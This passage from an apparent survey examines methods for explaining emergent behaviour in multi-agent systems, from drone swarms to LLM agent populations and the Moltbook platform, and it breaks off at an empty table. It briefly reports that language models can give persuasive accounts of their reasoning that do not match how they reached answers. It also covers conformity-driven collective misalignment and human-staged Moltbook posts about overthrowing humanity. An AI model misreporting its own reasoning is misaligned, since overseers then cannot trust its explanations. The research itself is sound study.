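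Here *n* is the number of agents, S is a group without agent *i*, |S| is its size, and *v*(S) is what the group achieves on its own. The sum runs over all such groups, including the empty one. The second bracket is what *i* adds by joining S. The first bracket weights each group so that φᵢ is the average of what *i* adds over all orders in which the agents could join the team.

Suppose robots A and B can together move a box worth 10, but neither can move it alone. If A joins first, it adds nothing, and if it joins second, it adds 10. Its Shapley value is the average, 5, and B's is the same. Now take two other robots that can each move a box worth 5 without help. Their Shapley values are also 5 each, although the first team's value comes entirely from acting together and none of the second team's does. The Shapley values also don't show that if one robot breaks down, the first team loses 10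 and the second loses 5.

Calculating exact values requires the result of every possible group, or 4,096 groups for twelve drones and about 10³⁰ for a hundred. Heuillet and colleagues therefore estimate the values from a sample. They also have to decide what an absent agent does, and they compare doing nothing, acting at random and copying another agent. In two families of simulated games, they found that the values gave good estimates of each agent's contribution. But they point out that the values are averages over many games and can't explain a single run or a particular action. The values therefore can't answer the operator of the divided swarm, who is asking about a single run.

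*MACIE* (Weinberg, 2025) adds a Synergy Index, which measures what the agents gain by acting together. It is the joint outcome minus the sum of the solo outcomes, divided by the larger of the two. (Information theory has a different measure of synergy, which concerns prediction.) For the robots that need each other, the index is (10 − 0) / 10 = 1. For the independent pair, it is (10 − 10) / 10 = 0. If each robot could move a box worth 5 alone, but together they got in each other's way and moved only one box, it would be (5 − 10) / 10 = −0.5. The index must use solo outcomes rather than Shapley values, because Shapley values always add up to the joint outcome and would make the index zero for every team.

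Weinberg tested MACIE on four simulated tasks and reports a Synergy Index of up to 0.461 and an average computing time of 0.79 seconds per data set. He cites an average Shapley value of 5.07, with little variation, as evidence that MACIE assigns credit accurately, but the size and consistency of the values don't show whether they are correct.

The index fixes the problem in the box example but does little to help the operator. A single drone can't split in two, so if a split counts as 1 and no split as 0, every solo outcome is 0 and the index is 1. It would be 1 for any split, whatever the cause, so the operator learns no more from it than from being told that the split was emergent.

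Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Agentic Systems*, raise a more general objection to Shapley values. They discuss systems in which programs built on language models plan, use tools and pass work to one another. Without the part that reads the input, the later parts have nothing to work on, so most of the groups of parts in the formula either fail or make no sense. When three parts are all indispensable, each gets a third of the credit, which doesn't help find the one that needs repair.

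### Asking a simulator what would have happened

In *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour*, Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues (2026) present AXIS, a method in which a language model runs experiments in a simulator before answering a user's question. They tested it on simulated traffic, where a user might ask why a car changed lanes.

1. AXIS converts the record of what the cars did into text and gives it to the language model along with the question.
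2. The language model chooses one of four commands: look up what a car was doing at a given time, remove a car, add a car, or make a car act differently from a given time.
3. The simulator carries out the command. If the command changes something, the other cars react to the change. AXIS converts the result into text.
4. The language model writes a provisional explanation, then chooses another command or stops. After at most ten rounds, it writes a final answer from everything in the conversation.

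In one scenario, car 1 cuts in front of car 0 and slows down to turn right, and car 0 moves to the left lane. The user asks why car 0 changed lanes.

| Command | Result | What the language model concluded |
|---|---|---|
| Look up car 1 at step 40 | It was changing lanes to the right | Car 1 was merging into car 0's lane |
| Remove car 1 | Car 0 stays in its lane | Car 0 was responding to car 1 |
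| Make car 0 keep its lane from step 40 | Both cars continue in the same lane | Staying would have been less safe and less efficient |
| Look up car 2 at step 60 | It was giving way | Car 2 had no influence |

Removing car 1 tests whether it was a cause in Woodward's sense. The conclusion about car 2 is weaker because the language model looked up what car 2 was doing but never removed it. Without the simulator, GPT-4.1's explanation was that car 1 had moved ahead and created space, which misses the real reason.

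Gyevnár and colleagues tested AXIS with five language models on ten scenarios with up to five cars. A different language model, Claude 3.5, rated the correctness of each explanation from 1 to 5 by comparing it with one the researchers had written. Claude also used each explanation to predict where the car was going and what it would do next.

| Language model | Correctness, without and with AXIS | Goal predicted correctly | Next action predicted correctly |
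|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.00 → 3.23 | 59% → 73% | 59% → 73% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.64 → 3.18 | 50% → 73% | 59% → 45% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.14 → 3.59 | 45% → 64% | 27% → 64% |
| o4-mini | 3.59 → 4.23 | 55% → 68% | 59% → 55% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.73 → 4.00 | 50% → 50% | 59% → 50% |

With no explanation, the judge correctly predicted the goal 56% of the time and the next action 53% of the time, so some explanations led to worse predictions than giving none.

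Correctness improved for all five models, but the standard errors are between 0.2 and 0.35 points, so no single improvement is conclusive. For AXIS, the researchers report the best round of each conversation, selected using the judge's own ratings. Taking the highest of several noisy ratings raises the score even if the extra rounds add nothing, and the models without the simulator seem to have had only one attempt. Scores for the separate rounds don't have this problem, and they were also sometimes higher than the scores without AXIS. No people rated the explanations, and the researchers say a study with human participants should follow.

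AXIS did well when all the drivers behaved normally, but it had difficulty with irrational drivers and hidden cars. It can test only the causes that its language model proposes. The language models never used the simulator to make a car behave irrationally, apparently because they treated every driver as obeying the rules of the road.

A method like this could find something about the drones that the twelve separate explanations leave out. If any one of the three drones at the back that favoured the hospital had favoured the school, the vote there would have been three to two for the school and the swarm would have stayed together. None of the three was trying to cause the split. Adding a drone above the building to relay messages would also have prevented it, though none of the four commands can remove the building itself. Gyevnár and colleagues tested only questions about single cars, and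 they don't know how well the method would work with many more agents.

All these answers depend on the simulator's accuracy. If the simulated drones respond to lost contact differently from the real ones, the counterfactuals are true only of the simulation.

### Reading logs at several levels

Someone who wants to know what happened, rather than what would have happened, needs records. Yan, Burattini and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-level Explainability Framework for Engineering and Understanding BDI Agents*, turn the log of a single program into short narratives at three levels. The narratives for developers use the terms of the programming language, those for designers use the program's beliefs, goals and intentions, and those for users use the terms of the task. The prototype covers only the first two levels.

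In *Exploiting the MAOP Approach for Multi-Level Explainability of Multi-Agent Systems*, Yan, Burattini and colleagues extend this to a whole organisation of programs. In their example, a man called Giacomo wants to build a house. A program acting for him auctions eight jobs to programs that represent building companies. The winners take on roles with obligations and deadlines. Company E wins the auction for the floors.

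| Level | An explanation at this level |
|---|---|
| Programming language | The system sent an "unfulfilled obligation" signal because the deadline was 20 February and company E finished the floors on 25 February |
| Design | Company E took the role of bricklayer because it had won the auction for the floors |
| Task | The house was late because the floors took longer than expected |

Mapping rules connect the levels by combining several low-level events into one higher-level event. For example, if the log records that an operation for making an auction started and finished, these two entries become a single design-level statement that the auction exists. Other rules link each event to an earlier one that explains it. At the design level, the explanation can come from the agents, their shared environment, the organisation or the interactions among these. For example, the bricklayer may not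 have started because the site isn't ready, and examining only the bricklayer's program wouldn't reveal this.

One way to link events, which Yan and colleagues describe as an option, is to explain an operation by the previous operation on the same object, but one event can come before another without causing it. Following a message from its sender to its recipient gives a better link. An obligation in the design is better still, because it specifies what would have happened otherwise. If the site had been ready, for example, the bricklayer would have had to start. The designers are still implementing this proposal and haven't yet evaluated it.

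Someone also has to write the mapping rules in advance. Anyone designing a system for building houses knows that a house can be late. The drones' log would contain every lost radio contact, but it would show a split only if a designer had foreseen one and written a rule for recognising it. Without that rule, an investigator would have to piece the split together from low-level events on twelve machines, whose clocks may not agree.

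### Explaining one agent at a time

Much interpretability research aims to explain a single model, as Nanda and colleagues did for modular addition. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that we shouldn't expect such explanations to cover everything an AI system does. A language model only gives a probability for each possible next token. The system also includes the software around the model, which picks a token and may add tools, memory or other models. "Though models may think, only systems behave," they write. They expect explanations of models to be least adequate when the rest of the system is complicated. Multi-agent systems are a notable case, which they compare to flocks of birds and markets. They regard their field's focus on models as a historical accident and suggest that a new field could study whole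 systems.

Zhu and colleagues explain why an investigator can't just collect explanations of all the parts. The investigator might have a map of the pixels that influenced the vision model, a list of the words that influenced the language model and a log of the tools the system used, but no common unit exists for comparing them. Errors can also take time to have an effect. A misread image at step *t* may limit the reasoning at step *t* + 2, lead to the wrong tool at *t* + 4 and cause a failure at *t* + 7. Explaining only the last action won't lead the investigator back to the image. If the system was serving many users at once, the investigator may have thousands of such explanations to sort through.

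They conclude that some failures of a system can't be reduced to the sum of the explanations of its parts. This is right if the explanations leave out how the parts interact, but it doesn't make the failures strongly emergent. Epstein's point about the bee applies here too, since a proper description of a drone includes how it responds to other drones. The split follows from the voting rule, the initial preferences and a list of which drones were in range of each other, and the twelve separate explanations lacked only that list.

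Explaining agents one at a time is also sometimes enough. Woodgate, Collins and colleagues, in *Re-Framing Transparency, Interpretability, and Explainability for Multi-Agent Systems*, say only that a system's behaviour cannot always be inferred from its individual agents. If all twelve drones use the same image model and it fails to recognise people covered in dust, explaining one drone's mistake explains why the whole swarm missed them. Zhu and colleagues agree that existing methods work well for the parts of a system that process images and text. An engineer also has to know how each drone behaves before simulating the swarm. Gyevnár and colleagues point out that people often ask about a single agent, though the answer can still involve the others.

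Asking a language-model agent for its reasons is less reliable. Zhu and colleagues cite evidence that a model can give a persuasive account of its reasoning that doesn't match how it reached its answer. Similar doubts apply to AXIS's explanations, even though its simulations provide real evidence. In one round, Llama removed a car it hadn't tested and based its explanation on that result alone, ignoring its earlier findings.

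### Looking for a leader

People may misunderstand even a correct explanation if they expect somebody to be in charge. In *Turtles, Termites, and Traffic Jams* (1994), Mitchel Resnick called this expectation the "centralized mindset". He found that people who see a pattern tend to assume that a leader organised it or that something in the surroundings set it off. Two high-school students modelling traffic with his StarLogo software first included a radar trap to slow the cars down. They expected traffic to flow freely without it, but jams still formed. Resnick's evidence comes mostly from close work with a small number of students, so it doesn't show how common this mindset is.

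Michelene Chi and co-authors argue in *Misconceived Causal Explanations for Emergent Processes* (2012) that people make such mistakes because they interpret most processes as a story in which someone or something acts for a purpose and each step leads to the next. This works for the circulation of the blood but not for ink spreading through water. The molecules of ink and water all move at random, and more ink leaves the crowded region because there is more of it there, but students often say that the ink moves in order to even itself out. Students learned about diffusion better after the researchers taught them the general features of emergent processes, so the habit can be changed, at least in a classroom. Neither Resnick nor Chi tested operators of robot swarms, who may differ from students in this respect.

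If these findings carry over, an operator might readily believe that five drones had followed a faulty one to the hospital. Ranking the drones by Shapley value could encourage this mistake, because the result looks like a list of culprits. "Car 0 moved because car 1 cut in" fits how people usually think about causes, and for a lane change it is also correct. For the swarm, the operator should probably be told explicitly that no drone was leading. The explanation can still be short, because the building is the kind of single cause that Miller found people expect.

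### The five questions

An operator can't always tell from the screen whether the outcome is real. When asked about the swarm that had stopped, one of the experts suggested that it hadn't stopped and was only avoiding obstacles. Outdated positions could also make a swarm look divided when it isn't. An exact description would include which drones were out of contact with which others, for how long, and where each group was heading.

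Engineers can usually reproduce the split, because they have the drones' programs and can run them in a simulator. Shapley values can't do this, since they only divide up a result that someone has already measured. A log lists the events in order but doesn't show that they had to end in a split.

Simulation is the best of the three tools for finding out what would have changed the outcome. It can show that one different vote at the back, or one relay drone, would have kept this swarm together on this flight. Shapley values average over many changes to the team, so they can't identify the change that would have mattered here.

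Simulation is much less useful for ruling out rival explanations. A broken radio could produce the same two groups as the building. So could a mission plan that deliberately divided the swarm, and one of the experts explained a missed casualty by suggesting that another group should have found it. Logs of commands, messages and radio contacts can distinguish these possibilities, if the drones kept them.

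During a rescue, the operator needs to know that a building is blocking the radio and that a drone above it would restore contact. An engineer who asks why the five drones at the back didn't wait for the others needs to know the voting rule, which ignores any drone out of range. The family of someone who died in the school may ask why a rescue service used drones that could split up without warning anyone. People made that decision, so the answer is more likely to be in the service's purchasing and testing records than in the drones' logs.

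## Conventions and shared bias in groups of language-model agents

The drones in the rescue example split up because of a voting rule their designers wrote. Nobody writes such a rule for agents built on language models. Each agent receives a description of its situation and gives an answer, so researchers must infer from many answers how the agents respond to one another.

A convention is a pattern of behavior that a group shares even though another would have worked just as well, such as shaking hands instead of bowing. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) tests whether groups of language-model agents form conventions without being asked to.

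### The naming game

Most of the groups had 24 agents, all running the same model. A program repeatedly picked two agents at random, and each chose a letter from a list without seeing the other's choice. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent had to maximise its own score and was given a record of its own last five games, with both players' choices and the points. Its instructions described a game between two players, without mentioning a group or that the partner changed, and nothing rewarded agreement beyond the pair.

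With ten letters to choose from, early matches are rare, but a single letter became dominant in every model's groups. This happened by about round 15 with Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and took longer with Llama 2, the oldest model. A round consists of as many games as there are agents. Groups of 200 Llama 3 agents needed about as many rounds as groups of 24.

### A preference that no single agent showed

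All the letters are equally good, so each should win equally often. To test this, Flint Ashery and colleagues reduced the list to Q and M. They first recorded thousands of opening choices by agents with nothing in memory, then let 40 groups play until each agreed on a letter.

| Model | Single agents that chose M first | Groups that settled on M |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48.7% | 40 of 40 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 50.8% | 40 of 40 |
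| Llama 2 70B | 50.1% | 36 of 40 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.2% | 26 of 40 |

None of the single-agent figures differs significantly from an even split. The groups clearly favoured M, except perhaps with Claude, where the split was 26 to 14. Forty tosses of a fair coin would give a split at least that uneven about 8% of the time.

The cause is how an agent responds to what it remembers. The next table gives some of the probabilities for Llama 3.1. If the model treated the two letters alike, the two figures in each row would be equal.

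| What the agent remembers | Chance that it chooses M | Chance of Q when Q and M trade places in the memory |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50.8% | 49.2% |
| Both chose M | 99.0% | 99.7% |
| It chose Q, its partner M | 95.1% | 99.5% |
| Both chose Q, then it chose Q and its partner M | 93.6% | 84.1% |
| It chose M and its partner Q, then it chose Q and its partner M | 84.8% | 45.1% |

Each agent roughly follows the rule of repeating a letter that matched and otherwise copying its partner. After one game, this rule still favors neither letter overall. After two, an agent chooses M about 56% of the time, averaged over the eight most likely memories, and most of that bias comes from agents that have failed twice (last row). The bias then grows because agents meet M more often, copy it after a mismatch, and repeat it after a match, which fills more memories with M until no agent chooses Q.

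Several controls rule out simpler causes. The program shuffled the list for every agent in every game, so M didn't win because of its position. The lean also appeared with two other versions of the instructions, and with random six-character strings chosen so that single agents had no initial preference. It appeared in a version of Llama 3.1 that wasn't fine-tuned to follow instructions, so this training isn't the source. In another test, with the whole alphabet available, both single agents and groups overwhelmingly chose A, so interaction isn't needed to explain that result.

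But the controls rule out only a preference in the first choice. The last row of the table also shows a bias in each agent, which a test with an empty memory cannot detect. Even a test after one game would have been misleading, because Llama 3.1 then chose M slightly less often than Q. As with Epstein's bee, once the description of an agent includes these responses, the group's preference is no longer mysterious.

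### From the rule to the group

In later work, *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) derived the group's behaviour from the model's probabilities of choosing each of two words, which they recorded for every possible memory. They then simulated groups using only these probabilities, and the results closely matched those of groups running the real model.

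For very large groups, an equation replaces the simulation:

d*x*ₖ/d*t* = −*x*ₖ + Σ *x*ᵢ *x*ⱼ *P*ₖ(*i*, *j*)

Here *x*ₖ is the share of agents with memory *k*, and *P*ₖ(*i*, *j*) is the chance that an agent with memory *i* ends up with memory *k* after meeting one with memory *j*. The first term counts agents leaving memory *k* and the second counts those arriving. For most pairs of words, the equation predicts that all agents will end up using the same word. It tracks only shares, so one can usually predict which word a large group will adopt without following any particular agent.

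Chance matters more in small groups, because a few lucky matches can decide the outcome. When GPT-4o agents chose between "White" and "African", the share of runs ending in "African" rose from 63% in the smallest groups shown to 100% in the largest. The group size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

Interaction can also reverse a preference. Single Llama 3.1 agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". When the choice was between "her" and "his", single agents of all four models had almost the same initial preferences, but groups of two models settled on one word and groups of the other two settled on the other. A developer who tested only single agents would have missed these differences.

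### Overturning a convention

Flint Ashery and colleagues also tested how stable a convention is. They filled every agent's memory with one letter, then introduced committed agents that always chose the other. With Claude, 5 committed agents in a group of 24 were enough to overturn a convention on either letter. That is 21%, close to the 25% found in a similar experiment with people.

Groups of Llama agents were much harder to move off M than off Q. With Llama 2, overturning M took 16 committed agents out of 24, a majority, while overturning Q took 11. With Llama 3.1, M took 10 and Q took none, since groups that started on Q switched to M by themselves. With Llama 3, in groups of 48, M took 6 and Q took 1, but these agents remembered only three games and the result rests on three runs. *Indirect tipping* (2026) suggests that small groups can be misleading, reporting that the number needed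 approaches the value predicted for very large populations as groups grow from 100 to 10,000 agents.

### What training data could still explain

Researchers have studied naming games since the 1990s, and their papers are probably in language models' training data. Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, argue that the agents may simply be reproducing known results. They showed 14 models the rules and asked what the game resembled, what to do after a success and how it would end. Most models identified the game as a coordination game and recommended repeating a successful choice. Fewer predicted that everyone would converge. Barrie and Törnberg also object that the simulation code itself discards other words after a match, which makes agreement more likely.

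In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli answer that discarding words treats both letters alike, so it can't explain why M wins. They also asked several models whether they were playing against one player or a whole population, and every answer was one player. If each pair had locked in its first successful letter, as the models recommended, different pairs would have kept different letters and the group would not have agreed. An agent following a memorised script also would not give up an established letter because of a committed minority.

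Both sides rely on asking the models, which is weak evidence about what produces their choices. A model can recognise a game without using what it has read about it, or use what it has read without mentioning it. The reversals are better evidence because they show that the agents respond to their partners. Together with the simulations from stored probabilities, they make it unlikely that the agents reproduced a memorised group outcome.

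Training may still explain why each agent responds as it does, while interaction explains how these responses lead to a convention. Papers on coordination games, or ordinary descriptions of people cooperating, could have taught a model to copy its partner after a mismatch. Nobody has traced why the model also treats Q and M differently. All 24 agents run the same model, so they share this quirk, whereas in a group of people different quirks might partly cancel out. Barrie and Törnberg think that properly separating the effects of training and interaction would require a game no model has seen, or control over the training data.

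### Up to a thousand agents

In August 2026, *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (Öz, 2026) described a simpler experiment, in which large groups of agents chose between two meaningless options. The study, *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2024), appeared as a preprint before *Science Advances* published it in 2026.

Half the agents start with each option. A program then picks one agent at a time, shows it a list of what all the others support, and asks which option it wants to support. The agents have no memory, get no reward and receive no instruction to agree. In nine of the ten models tested, the chance of choosing the first option roughly followed one formula:

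*P*(*m*) = ½ [tanh(β*m*) + 1]

Here *m* is the share of agents supporting the first option minus the share supporting the second, and β, which De Marzo and colleagues call the majority force, measures how strongly an agent follows the majority. Suppose 60 of 100 agents support the first option, so *m* is 0.2. If β is 2, the next agent chooses the first option with a probability of 69%, above the current 60%, so the majority tends to grow. If β is 0.5, the probability is only 55%, so the majority tends to shrink. The dividing line between growing and shrinking is β = 1.

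Complete agreement requires a stronger majority force, β. When nearly everyone agrees, an agent still picks the other option with a probability of about e^(−2β), so a group of *N* agents has about *N* × e^(−2β) dissenters at any time. This number falls below one when β exceeds half the natural logarithm of *N*, which is about 1.7 for 30 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. In most models, β also falls as the group grows, so complete agreement becomes extremely unlikely beyond a certain group size.

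De Marzo and colleagues estimate this limit at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. They found no limit for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in groups of up to 1,000, the largest size they tested. More capable models generally had higher limits. The evidence for the largest groups is thin, because the preprint's timings for GPT-4 Turbo include only one run with 1,000 agents. De Marzo told Öz that the agents have a basic ingredient of coordination, but this doesn't mean they can work together on complex tasks.

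The cause of the limit is uncertain. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) attributes it to the length of the lists models read, because they recognise a large majority at any group size but have more trouble recognising a small majority as the list grows. However, De Marzo and colleagues found that list length made no major difference in simple counting tasks. The difficulty may arise only when a model has to choose an option instead of counting.

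The experiment also differs from the naming game in that every agent sees the state of the whole group. Nobody told the thousand agents to agree, but the program gave each of them an up-to-date list of everyone's choice. Flint Ashery and colleagues use "emergence" in the strict sense only when interactions are purely local, though they accept that many researchers use the word more loosely.

When the options have meaning, agents also have leanings. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues, 2026) adds a bias *h* to the formula, replacing β*m* with β(*m* + *h*). In one test, groups of 50 agents running Google's Gemma 3 chose between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification". Groups that started evenly split always moved towards the first option, but groups that started with 90% on the second nearly always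 stayed there. Adding 35 agents that always chose the second option could also move a group to it, and the group stayed there after they left. Although the agents have no memory, explaining a group's position therefore requires knowing its history as well as the rule its agents follow.

### Measuring emergence

In all these experiments, researchers could see what the outcome was and then look for the interactions behind it. Some researchers instead want a number that shows whether a group is more than a collection of separate agents. One candidate is synergy, the information about an outcome that the parts carry jointly and none carries alone. (Weinberg's Synergy Index measures something else.)

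The standard example uses two random bits, A and B, each 0 or 1 with equal probability. The outcome is their exclusive-or, which is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they are the same.

| A | B | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

Someone who learns that A is 0 still has no idea of the outcome, because B is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Learning only B is just as useless, but learning both settles the outcome. Mutual information, written *I*, measures in bits how much learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Here *I*(A; outcome) and *I*(B; outcome) are both 0, while *I*(A, B; outcome) is 1. In general, one can divide the joint information into four parts:

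*I*(A, B; outcome) = unique to A + unique to B + redundancy + synergy

For the exclusive-or, the whole bit is synergy. If A and B were both copies of the outcome, either one would be enough to determine it, and the whole bit would be redundancy. The Shapley values of A and B would be half a bit each in both cases.

### Riedl's guessing groups

*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) applied such measures to groups of ten GPT-4.1 agents. Each agent proposes a whole number, and the ten numbers have to add up to a hidden target. The agents don't see one another's guesses or know how many agents there are. They learn only whether the total was too high or too low. If all ten raise their guesses by 5, the total rises by 50 and may overshoot the target, so they do better if they react differently from one another.

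Riedl compared three sets of instructions, each with 200 groups. The first contained only the rules, the second also gave each agent a persona with a name, occupation and personality, and the third added an instruction to think about what other agents might do.

One of his tests asks whether the group's current error predicts its next error better than the separate guesses do:

*S* = *I*(*V*ₜ; *V*ₜ₊₁) − Σ *I*(*X*ₖ,ₜ; *V*ₜ₊₁)

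Here *V* is the difference between the total and the target, and *X*ₖ is agent *k*'s guess minus an equal share of the target. A positive *S* indicates synergy. If several agents carry the same information, the sum counts it several times, so *S* can be negative even when there is some synergy. Another test measures how much information two agents' current guesses give together about their next guesses that neither gives alone.

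Short records can show synergy by chance. Riedl therefore compared the scores with those of shuffled data, in which he either mixed up which agent had made which guess or shifted the agents' guesses in time relative to one another. Taken together, the groups showed more synergy than the shuffled data on both tests, under each set of instructions. But on the first test, only about 3.5% of groups were individually significant at the 5% level, no more than chance would produce. The evidence comes from combining hundreds of groups, and the test would rarely establish synergy in a single run.

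Agents differed more consistently from one another when they were given personas, and still more consistently when they were also told to think about others. The guesses of three agents together reliably predicted the group's next error only with that last instruction, and they predicted it hardly better than the guesses of the best two. Yet success rates were similar under all three sets of instructions. Neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success on its own, but groups with more of both did better.

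Three other models gave broadly similar results. Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest, mostly kept overshooting in both directions, and Qwen3 agents sometimes got stuck reasoning endlessly about what to do. Riedl tested only one task and warns against taking synergy as a sign of sophisticated thinking.

### Does a synergy score explain anything?

Suppose the outcome were 1 when the two bits are the same instead of when they differ. Every outcome in the table would flip, but the synergy would still be one bit. We therefore can't determine from the score which of the two opposite rules produced the outcome, and an explanation has to supply that rule.

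The score also doesn't show what caused what. Someone could choose the outcome first, toss a coin for A and then set B so that the exclusive-or gives that outcome. All four rows would be as likely as before and the synergy would still be one bit, even though the outcome was fixed before A and B. Riedl's measures reduce this problem by predicting later events from earlier ones, though something else could still influence both. Because he assigned the instructions at random, his study does show that they changed how the agents coordinated.

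Emergence can also produce a low score. Once everyone in a naming game chooses M, no uncertainty remains about the next choice, so the mutual information and the synergy are both zero. The convention still results from interaction, and the table of the agents' responses still explains how it arose.

A high synergy score confirms that there is something to explain and can describe the outcome more exactly than the word "emergent" does. It also shows that studying the agents separately will miss something. An engineer with a thousand groups to inspect could use the scores to decide which to examine first, but would then have to find out how the agents respond to one another.

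### The five questions

The conventions are real and easy to describe exactly by counting the agents that use each letter. The group's bias is equally clear for the Llama models but doubtful for Claude. Riedl's synergy is real on average across many groups, but much harder to establish for any one group.

In the naming game, the group's behavior can be derived unusually completely, because the probabilities of a single agent's answers are enough to reproduce it. De Marzo and colleagues derive agreement from a simpler rule with one parameter, which they have to measure separately for each model and group size. A synergy score doesn't derive the group's behavior from that of its agents.

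Many changes would have altered the outcomes, including a different model, other words, a larger group or more committed agents. Limiting what agents see can also prevent agreement. *Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives* (2026) describes agents that follow the majority of their neighbours and get stuck before the whole group agrees, most of them surrounded by neighbours of their own colour. In groups that mixed 12 agents of a larger model with 12 of a smaller one from the same family, the larger model's label tended to win, according to *Who Is the Influencer?* (2026).

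The researchers can rule out a leader because they wrote the program that pairs the agents. They also know that every agent is a language model, which nobody can assume on an open platform such as Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The controls rule out list order and a preference in the first choice, but training data remains a possible source of the agents' rule.

Groups choose M even though single agents have no preference, because the model favours M after certain failures and the group multiplies the effect. There is no explanation for why Llama 3.1 responds to those failures in this way. In *Towards Ethical Multi-Agent Systems of Large Language Models*, Lee, Lauscher and Albrecht (2025) criticise work on such groups for documenting failures without explaining why they emerge, and they want researchers to trace the causes inside the models. In the naming game, their criticism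 is fair about the model's responses but too harsh about the convention, which those responses do explain. The record of who met whom in the first few rounds explains why a particular group of Claude agents settled on Q, as 14 of the 40 groups did.

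## Moltbook and the question of who was acting

In the naming game, the researchers knew that nobody was telling the agents which letter to choose. On Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents, nobody could be sure that people weren't telling the agents what to do. The entrepreneur Matt Schlicht launched the site on 28 January 2026. People could read it, but only agents were supposed to post, comment and vote. Most of the agents ran on OpenClaw, open-source software that gives a language model access to its owner's files and accounts and runs it at intervals to carry out tasks.

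Within days, agents had posted about being conscious, proposed their own language and announced a religion called Crustafarianism ("The Church of Molt is open. 63 Prophet seats remain"). Hindustan Times' *AI agents, Moltys, on Moltbook are reacting to humans* described a manifesto calling for a "purge" of humans. Elon Musk called this "the very early stages of the singularity", the point at which AI surpasses human intelligence. Many people took the posts to be behaviour that had emerged among the agents.

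It soon became clear that people could post too. ABP Live's *Did Humans Fake Moltbook's AI Conversations?* reports that Gal Nagli, a researcher at the security firm Wiz, found that anyone with an API key, which works like a password for software, could post directly. His own agent had registered 500,000 accounts. The Daily Dot's *Is Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, actually real?* describes a user who published screenshots showing how they had directed their bot to post a plan to "overthrow humanity". According to ETV Bharat's *The Curious Case Of 'AI-Only' Social Platform Moltbook* (2026), Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute investigated the three most viral screenshots of agents discussing private communication. He linked two of them to people marketing AI messaging apps, and the third showed a post that didn't exist.

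These cases show that people sometimes directed the agents, but not how often.

### The rhythm of the posts

In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) used the times of posts to estimate how often people told agents to post. OpenClaw wakes each agent on a schedule called a heartbeat, and Li gives four hours as the minimum interval for Moltbook. An agent left alone should therefore post at fairly even intervals, but a person can disrupt this pattern by telling it to post at any moment.

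1. Li took every agent with at least five posts. Comments didn't count, because an agent can reply as soon as somebody mentions it.
2. For each agent, Li listed the gaps between consecutive posts and dropped any shorter than a second as probable duplicates.
3. Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps by their mean. The result is the coefficient of variation, which measures how uneven the gaps are relative to their average length.
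4. Li classed agents below 0.5 as autonomous and agents above 1 as human-influenced, and left those in between undecided.

Two made-up agents show how the calculation works. Each publishes five posts in 16 hours.

| Agent | Gaps in hours | Mean | Standard deviation | Coefficient of variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3, 5, 3, 5 | 4 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Second | 1, 1, 1, 13 | 4 | 5.2 | 1.3 |

Every gap in the first series is one hour from the mean, so the standard deviation is 1 hour. In the second series, the gaps are 3, 3, 3 and 9 hours from the mean. The squares of these distances average 27, so the standard deviation is the square root of 27, or about 5.2 hours. Li's rule would class the first agent as autonomous and the second as human-influenced.

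Li collected 226,938 posts and 447,043 comments from 55,932 agents over fourteen days. Only 9,838 agents had posted often enough for the test, so the other 82% have no result. Of those tested, 15.3% were classified as autonomous, 54.8% as human-influenced and 29.9% as undecided. The agents classified as autonomous make up less than 3% of the total.

### The outage as a check

Li had no list of agents known to be autonomous or prompted, so the main check on the labels comes from an outage. Wiz had found that anyone could read Moltbook's database. The site went offline on 31 January, and when it returned, every agent's owner had to reconnect it. Of the agents that posted in the first six hours, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall (though Li's figures for the whole fortnight would make the overall share 54.8%). Li concludes that people who prompted their agents by hand came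 back first, which would support the labels.

It isn't clear that the labels predict this, since scheduled agents also needed their owners to reconnect them. Elsewhere, Li reports that 47.9% of active authors looked autonomous in the days after the restart, and explains that scheduled agents had resumed before people did. The outage is a weak test of the labels if Li would accept either order as confirmation.

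The outage may also have created some of the irregularity. By the times Li gives, it lasted 68 hours. An agent with forty gaps of exactly four hours and one of 68 would have a coefficient of variation of about 1.8, so it would count as human-influenced even if nobody had ever prompted it. Li states the outage's length as 44 hours, which would still give 1.2. Li mentions removing gaps of less than a second but doesn't mention removing the outage gap. If Li left it in, agents that posted both before the outage and soon after it would tend to look irregular regardless of who was running them.

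Even the dates are uncertain, because *Autoreflection* (Lewis, 2026) quotes Moltbook posts from 1 and 2 February, when the site was offline according to Li.

In a second check, Li looked for signs of human purposes in the posts, such as advertising, and found no significant association with irregular timing. Li takes this to mean that timing and content reveal different kinds of human influence, but it could also mean that timing is a weak indicator of human influence.

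### Where the viral themes began

Li used keywords to find the first post on each of six themes that had made headlines, then examined the timing of its author's posts and how much rarer the theme became after the outage.

| Theme | Timing of the first author | Fall after the outage | Li's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
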